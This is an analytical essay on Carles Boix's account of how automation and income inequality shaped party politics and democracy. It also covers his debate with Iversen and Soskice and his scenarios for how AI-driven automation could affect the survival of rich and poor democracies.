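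Their share of the vote also fell, but only after the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008. Boix puts their support at 45 per cent of the electorate, which at the same turnout means about 67 per cent of votes cast. His 2023 paper dates this figure to 2010, but in the 2020 talk he gave it as the current figure. The later date seems more likely, because the 2010 date would mean the parties lost about thirteen points of vote share in two or three years.

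Boix thinks these incentives help to explain why mainstream parties changed so little. A party loses one vote relative to its main rival when a supporter abstains, but two when the supporter switches to that rival. After converging in the postwar decades, the centre-left and centre-right kept similar programmes and remained committed to globalisation. Boix also mentions that growing numbers of pensioners and international competition may have left governments less money to respond with.

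### How nationalist parties won workers' votes

Boix explains the later revolt by mapping party competition on two axes. The horizontal axis is compensation, which runs from low taxes and little redistribution to high taxes and a lot of redistribution. The vertical axis is openness to trade and immigration.

In the postwar decades, middle-class and working-class voters disagreed about compensation but held similar views on openness. Rich countries traded mostly with each other, so few industrial workers faced competition from poor countries. The main parties of left and right could therefore compete for centrist voters on compensation alone. Once factories moved abroad, many workers wanted protection, while part of the middle class became keener on globalisation. The main parties still favoured openness, which left room for a party that opposed it.

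A worker can switch to such a party without changing any opinion. Suppose each dimension runs from 0 to 10, and a worker stands at 7 on compensation and 2 on openness. The mainstream left party is at 6 and 7, and a nationalist party is at 4 and 2. The worker votes for the party with the smaller distance:

distance² = (gap on compensation)² + *w* × (gap on openness)²

Here *w* is the weight of openness relative to compensation. The squared distance is 1 + 25*w* for the left party and 9 for the nationalist party. If openness does not matter, the worker votes for the left. Once *w* passes 0.32, the worker votes for the nationalists, even though they offer less compensation than the worker wants. These invented numbers illustrate why the left cannot always win workers back by promising more redistribution. In Boix's sketch, the left nevertheless responds by moving further left on compensation.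 His example is the contest between Donald Trump and Bernie Sanders.

In the mid-2000s, populist parties won at least twice, and sometimes three times, as large a share of the vote in the poorest fifths of the population as in the richest. By 2023, close to a quarter of European voters supported the far right or far left. Electoral rules affected how soon this discontent became visible. Proportional representation gave new parties seats early, whereas in Britain the anti-EU party UKIP won few seats, and voters revolted through the 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union.

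Boix dislikes the word "populism" and prefers to call these movements nationalist or anti-globalisation. He accepts that politicians helped create the demand they met. In his 2022 summary of the book, he writes that political entrepreneurs gained ground in the early 2000s by promising to undo globalisation, and that the Great Recession strengthened their appeal.

Other scholars think culture matters more than jobs. In *Cultural Backlash* (2019), Pippa Norris and Ronald Inglehart argue that people who grew up in postwar prosperity became more liberal about religion, sex and national identity. Once liberal values had spread far enough, conservatives felt they were becoming strangers in their own country and turned to authoritarian leaders. Economic crises and immigration strengthened this reaction.

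*民主主義の現在を理解するための3つの理論* (Kawanaka 2021), a Japanese review of three books on democracy, including Boix's, reports how Norris and Inglehart tested their theory with international surveys. Older generations held more authoritarian values, and age mattered more than economic hardship for these values. Hardship had a clearer effect on distrust of the political establishment. They found support for both explanations in Trump's 2016 election, but no evidence that economic grievances mattered in the British referendum.

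These results suggest that Boix explains distrust better than he explains why it turned into nationalism. His income figures do not separate the effect of income from that of education, since people on low incomes also tend to have less education, and education goes with more liberal values. Boix also argues that the disaffected first abstained and later voted for populists, but abstention is highest among the young, while authoritarian parties do best among the old. The people who stopped voting in the 1980s may have started voting again in middle age, as nationalists, but showing this would require data that follow the same people over several decades.

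### The debate with Iversen and Soskice

Torben Iversen, a political scientist at Harvard, and David Soskice, a political economist at the London School of Economics, give governments a much larger role. Their book *Democracy and Prosperity* appeared in the same year as Boix's, and in 2020 they and Boix reviewed each other's books and replied to the reviews.

Iversen and Soskice consider economic change but, as Kawanaka explains, put democratic institutions at the centre of their theory. In their view, democracy and advanced capitalism support each other. Elected governments promote the knowledge economy by keeping markets competitive and paying for education and research. These policies produce a large class of educated voters who do well in the new economy and punish any government that damages it. People who work in services for this class, or who hope their children will join it, often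 vote the same way. Firms cannot easily escape democratic control by moving abroad, because they depend on networks of skilled people in particular places.

Boix objected that no government foresaw the result. He is probably right, but governments that opened markets and expanded universities still influenced which jobs survived and who could fill them. The theory also requires little foresight, since voters only have to reward policies that turn out well for them. Boix's own data also support Iversen and Soskice here, because they show a rise in economic freedom large enough to have required many political decisions. On an index that runs from 0 to 10, developed economies averaged about 6.75 between 1950 and 1975, while North America and Western Europe reached around 8 in the twenty-first century.

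His objection that capitalism also thrived under dictatorships is stronger. Iversen and Soskice count South Korea, Taiwan and Singapore among the few places that have joined the advanced economies. Kawanaka points out that all three were still largely authoritarian when they stopped being middle-income countries. South Korea and Taiwan later became democracies, but Singapore is hardly one. Advanced capitalism can evidently develop without democracy, even if democracy often follows.

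Democracies tend to have freer markets. In Boix's figures for 1975, full democracies and countries with no democracy differed by 0.9 points on the same index, after allowing for income. This correlation does not establish that democracy and free markets sustain each other, since it could arise because free markets help democracy, because democracies choose freer markets, or because some third factor encourages both.

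Boix also argued that one favourable period cannot prove a rule, which seems the most serious objection. Most of the evidence that capitalism and democracy support each other comes from rich countries since 1945. Germany was already a leading industrial power when its democracy collapsed in 1933. But the same objection applies to Boix, because his theory has only one era in which technology favoured equality and democracy was secure.

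In their *Response to Carles Boix's review of Democracy and Prosperity* (2020), Iversen and Soskice take a calmer view of populism than Boix does. They trace it to the old middle class of the Detroit era, whose members resent immigrants and the poor more than they resent the knowledge economy. In their view, these voters are too few to form a lasting majority, and better access to education would reduce their number. Iversen and Soskice worry more about falling social mobility, because parents who no longer expect their children to join the economy's winners have less reason to vote with them.

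The British referendum counts against part of this optimism. A majority voted to leave the country's largest market, and that single vote was enough to change economic policy for years. But the theory does explain why rising inequality has not produced a general demand for redistribution, which Boix's chain from inequality to conflict leaves unclear. Many voters are doing well out of the new economy, and many of those who are not have little sympathy for the poor.

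In his 2023 paper, Boix rejects a deterministic reading of his argument and adds that rich countries have the most choice because they can afford to compensate the losers. Politics plays a much smaller part in his explanation of wages. Kawanaka reads him as treating innovation as a cause that politics does not influence.

Boix's own evidence suggests that governments played a larger role than his account gives them. He notes that incomes diverged most in heavily deregulated economies, while some European countries kept earnings inequality unchanged but had weak growth in private employment as a result. Firms in all these countries were buying much the same computers, so technology can explain why mid-level jobs came under pressure throughout the rich world, but the differences in pay inequality between countries are due in good part to government rules.

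## Artificial intelligence: whether wealth can protect democracy when incomes diverge

Boix expects artificial intelligence (AI) to widen the income gaps that computers opened, and also to make rich countries richer. In his theory, wider income gaps harm democracy and greater wealth helps it. Weighing the two effects in *AI and the Economic and Informational Foundations of Democracy*, Boix (2021) concludes that rich democracies will probably survive and that poorer ones are in more danger.

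### Quasi-automation and full automation

Boix considers two scenarios. Under quasi-automation, machines replace everyone except very highly skilled workers. Under full automation, machines replace those workers too, and the owners of capital receive all the income from production.

| | Quasi-automation | Full automation |
|---|---|---|
| Owners of capital | Gain | Gain strongly |
| Highly educated workers | Gain | Lose |
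| Other workers | Lose | Lose |
| Average income in rich countries | Rises | Rises |
| Average income in poorer countries | Stagnates or falls | Stagnates or falls |
| Income inequality | High | Extreme, if capital is expensive |

How badly ordinary workers fare under quasi-automation depends on how many can train for skilled jobs and whether enough such jobs exist. In his 2023 paper, Boix doubts that schooling will equalise pay as much as it once did. When most jobs required low or moderate skills, schools could make up for much of the difference in people's talents and upbringing. If future jobs require very high skills, those differences may matter more.

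Ownership of the machines matters in both scenarios. If AI is expensive to develop, a small number of very rich people will own most of it. If it makes machinery cheap, many people could run small automated workshops of their own. Boix thinks either could happen. Income had already shifted from workers to owners before the current AI systems appeared. The American labour share fell from about 64 per cent in the postwar decades to 58 per cent, and in industries that spend heavily on research it fell from 80 per cent in the mid-1970s to 60 per cent in 2011.

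Automation may also change what employers and workers want from government. A firm that hires only a small part of the workforce has less reason than Detroit's employers had to support taxes for everyone's schooling, and people with no prospect of a well-paid AI job may prefer cash to training. Boix points out that by early 2021 Apple, Google, Microsoft and Facebook were each worth at least fifteen times as much as General Motors at its peak, with workforces of 58,000 to 163,000. He puts General Motors' largest American workforce at 97,000, but the company employed more than 600,000 Americans in the late 1970s, which makes his point stronger.

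Poorer countries fare worse because many of them industrialised by offering cheap labour. If a factory needs hardly any workers, its owner can save on transport by building it near customers in Europe or North America. Middle-income countries could then lose their export industries, and the poorest might never get the factories that have historically been the first step out of poverty. Their governments also have less money to compensate the losers, and many do not face competitive elections that would push them to try.

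Research on industrial robots provides some evidence for this. In a 2025 paper on Mexico, Boix, González-Rostani and Owen find that automation in rich countries affected Mexican exports and jobs, and that organised crime and support for left-wing populism rose as a result. Mexico exports a lot to the United States, so the effect may be weaker elsewhere.

### Expert work and jobs since 2021

In 2021 Boix thought quasi-automation the more probable scenario. He relied on Carl Frey and Michael Osborne, who in 2017 rated the risk of computerisation as high for transport, office support and factory work, and much lower for specialists who develop "novel ideas and artifacts". Forecasts already varied widely. The World Bank estimated that 50 to 60 per cent of jobs in Europe and the United States could be automated, while Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn put the share of highly automatable jobs in the OECD,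 a group of mostly rich countries, at 9 per cent.

AI has since become good at work that Frey and Osborne considered fairly safe, including writing software and proving new mathematical theorems. The preprint *AI's Economy and Its Political and Institutional Consequences* (2026) suggests that AI may affect especially nonroutine jobs, which is nearly the opposite of the earlier ranking. It also shows that predictions from current models still vary widely about which occupations are vulnerable.

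Employment had changed much less by 2025. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that some firms had become more reluctant to hire for entry-level jobs because of AI, but Gimbel and colleagues found no systematic evidence of widespread job losses. Highly paid occupations in the United States were still growing. These findings are consistent with the early stages of several different futures, and they predate the much stronger AI systems of 2026. In May of that year a task force of the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, called AI's effects on labour "still unpredictable" in its *Preliminary Findings Task Force Report*.

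If AI can replace experts as readily as clerks, quasi-automation may be brief or never arrive. This matters politically because millions of well-educated voters do well under quasi-automation and have reason to defend the system. Full automation would hurt almost everyone who lives from work, so a huge majority would favor redistribution, and it would face a small group of owners with enormous resources.

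AI could also make ordinary workers' skills more valuable, a possibility neither scenario includes. The Hamilton Project, an economic policy group, describes AI that helps people do their existing tasks better, take on new ones and acquire expertise. In Boix's account, the machines of the Detroit era did something like this for semiskilled workers.

### Why wealth might protect democracy

Boix counts 69 democratic breakdowns between 1800 and 2007. Half happened in countries with an income per head below $2,500, a third in countries between $2,500 and $5,000, and none in countries above $10,000. In the GovAI talk he put the risk of breakdown at about 6 per cent a year for poor democracies and practically zero for very rich ones. At the higher rate, fewer than a third of democracies would last twenty years.

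But hardly any country was that rich before 1950, so most of the evidence about rich democracies comes from a period when they were also fairly equal. Boix raises the possibility that high income has merely stood in for equality, in which case growing inequality could destroy even a rich democracy. In the 2020 talk, he favored equality over wealth alone as the explanation.

His 2021 chapter gives wealth a larger independent role, partly because rich countries have almost eliminated the extreme poverty that used to cause riots, revolutions and coups. Over 90 per cent of people in Europe and North America now have incomes that would have put them in the top 5 per cent in the early nineteenth century. He also draws on work with Pablo Beramendi and Daniel Stegmueller that covers countries worldwide from 1900 to 2017. After allowing for lasting differences between countries and for worldwide changes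 from year to year, they find that democracy is more common where incomes are higher and more equal, and that inequality does less harm as countries get richer. Many of the inequality figures are estimates, because the researchers extrapolated backwards where data were missing.

Boix explains the pattern by the declining value of extra income. Rich people who lose an election may face higher taxes, but the richer they are, the less they miss the money. If they are rich enough, they would suffer more from blocking democracy than from paying the higher taxes.

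An illustration with invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose that a person's well-being, or utility, is:

utility = −1 ÷ income

A 30 per cent tax reduces an income of 10 to 7, and utility from −0.1 to −0.143, a loss of 0.043. Suppose also that blocking democracy, by a coup or by repression, lowers each rich person's utility by 0.01. The rich block democracy only if the tax would lower their utility by more than that.

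| Society | Income of a rich person | Tax under democracy | Loss of utility | Choice of the rich |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor and unequal | 10 | 30% | 0.043 | Block democracy |
| Poor and equal | 10 | 5% | 0.005 | Accept it |
| Rich and unequal | 100 | 30% | 0.0043 | Accept it |

The result depends heavily on the formula for utility. If utility is the logarithm of income, a common assumption in economics, a 30 per cent tax lowers utility by 0.357 whether income is 10 or 100. Growth then gives the rich no extra reason to accept democracy. For Boix's argument to work, the value of an extra dollar has to fall faster as income rises than it does under logarithmic utility.

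Economists measure this speed as the percentage by which the value of an extra dollar falls when income rises by 1 per cent. It is 1 for logarithmic utility and 2 in the illustration. Richard Layard, Guy Mayraz and Stephen Nickell, whose 2008 paper Boix cites, estimated it at 1.26 from surveys of happiness in more than fifty countries. The argument still works at that value, but a tenfold rise in income reduces the pain of a given tax rate by about 45 per cent, compared with 90 per cent in the illustration.

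According to figures in the GovAI talk, American income per head has grown about twelvefold since 1870. With a value of 1.26, that growth would roughly halve the pain of a given tax rate. But raising the rate from 30 to 50 per cent would double it, cancelling the benefit of growth. If AI makes incomes so unequal that voters demand much higher taxes, further growth may not be enough to make the rich accept them.

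The cost of blocking democracy may not stay fixed either. If a coup costs the rich a certain share of their income, through strikes or lost trade, that loss becomes easier to bear as they get richer, just as the tax does, so wealth would make no difference to their choice. AI could also lower that cost by making repression easier. Boix notes that China had 176 million surveillance cameras by 2017, and that governments can use surveillance data to find and stop opponents one by one, which provokes less resistance than indiscriminate force. He expects strong democracies to pass laws against this kind of abuse. In the illustration, though, the rich and unequal society also blocks democracy once the cost of doing so falls below 0.0043.

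### Inequality beyond the historical range

In the data for 1900 to 2017, the Gini index ranges from 25 to more than 80 in poor countries but only from 20 to 45 in rich ones, so the data can't show how democracy would fare in a rich country with a Gini index of 60 or 70. Quasi-automation might keep inequality near the range that rich countries have experienced, but full automation with a few owners would push it far beyond that range. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) considers such a case, in which human-level AI concentrates the world economy and breaks democratic institutions. Carvalho treats this as a tail risk, an unlikely but very damaging outcome.

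Oil exporters may be the closest existing parallel to a fully automated economy, because most of their income comes from an asset that needs few workers. They are also the main exceptions to the rule that rich countries are democracies, as Boix acknowledges. In his theory, the people who control oil wells have much to fear from elections, because the wells cannot move and whoever wins power can take the revenue. AI might be different because its owners can take their know-how to another country, which gives them less to fear from elections.

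This answer has weakened since 2021. According to *AI's Economy and Its Political and Institutional Consequences*, the computing that AI requires has concentrated capital and increased investment in fixed assets, which gives technology companies a stronger interest in capturing their regulators. Data centres are much harder to move than software. Even where owners can move their wealth out of reach, they may tolerate democracy because it can't tax them much. Elections would then survive but do little to reduce inequality.

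### Whether elections correct the problem

Boix's other reason for optimism is that politicians risk losing office if they ignore a harmed majority, so they may pay for retraining, compensate the losers or even block some technologies. If these policies work, they reduce conflict before anyone has reason to abandon democracy. He calls this process re-equilibration and says it works only if the shock isn't too sudden and politicians still answer to ordinary voters.

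The second condition is already in some doubt in the United States. The richest 0.01 per cent of households gave 10 to 15 per cent of all contributions to federal campaigns until the early 1990s, but 40 per cent in 2012. They gave about as much as trade unions in the 1980s, and four times as much by 2012. AI would add to the fortunes of people who can already spend heavily on politics.

Boix's history of the computer era also suggests that any political correction would be slow. Voters' discontent took decades to change party politics, and the nationalist parties that then gained support did little about automation.

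### Erosion in rich democracies

Boix's record covers only outright breakdowns, but democracy can deteriorate a long way before it breaks down. The V-Dem Institute in Gothenburg uses expert assessments to score each country on the quality of its elections, civil liberties and limits on executive power. Its 2026 press release, *Democratic Backsliding Reaches Western Democracies*, reports that the American score fell by 24 per cent in one year and that the country dropped from 20th to 51st out of 179.

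*Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) no longer classifies the United States as a liberal democracy, for the first time in more than fifty years. Its measure of legislative constraints on the president fell by a third in 2025, to its lowest point in over a century. It also lists Italy and the United Kingdom among the countries where democracy has begun to decline. Its scores for American elections did not fall, but V-Dem updates these only in national election years, and 2025 was not one. Schmitz (2026), in *State of U.S. democracy reaches new low, report finds*, reports that the International Institute for Democracy and Electoral Assistance, which produces its own ratings, also found American democracy at its lowest level in fifty years of measurement.

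None of these countries has become a dictatorship, so Boix's claim about breakdowns above $10,000 still holds. The political scientist Daniel Treisman (2021) made a similar case from historical data, estimating that the risk of breakdown in the United States was far lower than in any democracy that had failed. But the sharp American decline came later, and wealth may protect a democracy less once a decline is under way.

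In *How Democracies Prevail*, Boese and co-authors separate the start of a democracy's decline from the breakdown that may follow. Richer democracies are less likely to start declining. Once a decline has started, however, they find no link between wealth and survival, and only one democracy in five avoids breakdown. The United States probably has better odds than that, since the figure must come mostly from poorer countries, and they find that strong courts and a long democratic past help. Still, the findings weaken the argument that, because no rich democracy has broken down, American democracy won't either.

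V-Dem attributes the American decline to the concentration of power in the presidency, and it is unclear how much inequality contributed, so the decline is not evidence about AI. But it does show that a very rich democracy can lose many of its safeguards within a year, which leaves less time to correct problems through elections.

### Boix's remedies

Boix would begin with education that prepares people for flexible, creative work alongside AI. He also wants active antitrust policy to keep markets competitive, and limits on corporate campaign donations. He favours a scheme for party funding by Bruce Ackerman and Ian Ayres, in which every citizen gets a fixed sum to give to candidates, and private donations pass through a blind trust so that politicians don't know who donated.

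If AI creates a permanently unemployed class, Boix proposes "universal basic capital". Each person would receive a sum at birth and could spend only the returns, starting in adulthood. A tax on robots could pay for it. He prefers this to a universal basic income, which he thinks would discourage work and schooling and let employers pay less. He also recommends that rich countries gradually open their borders, since migration may become the main way out of poverty for people in poorer countries.

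Education helps only while there are skilled jobs to train for, so it is a remedy for quasi-automation but not for full automation. Capital grants would work in both scenarios, and under full automation they would be close to essential, because ownership would be the only source of market income. Boix would introduce them only after AI had reduced the number of jobs. By then the owners of AI would be richer and better able to block the tax that pays for the grants, and workers who might have threatened to strike would have lost most of their bargaining power. There is a good case for starting earlier, while employers still need most voters' work.
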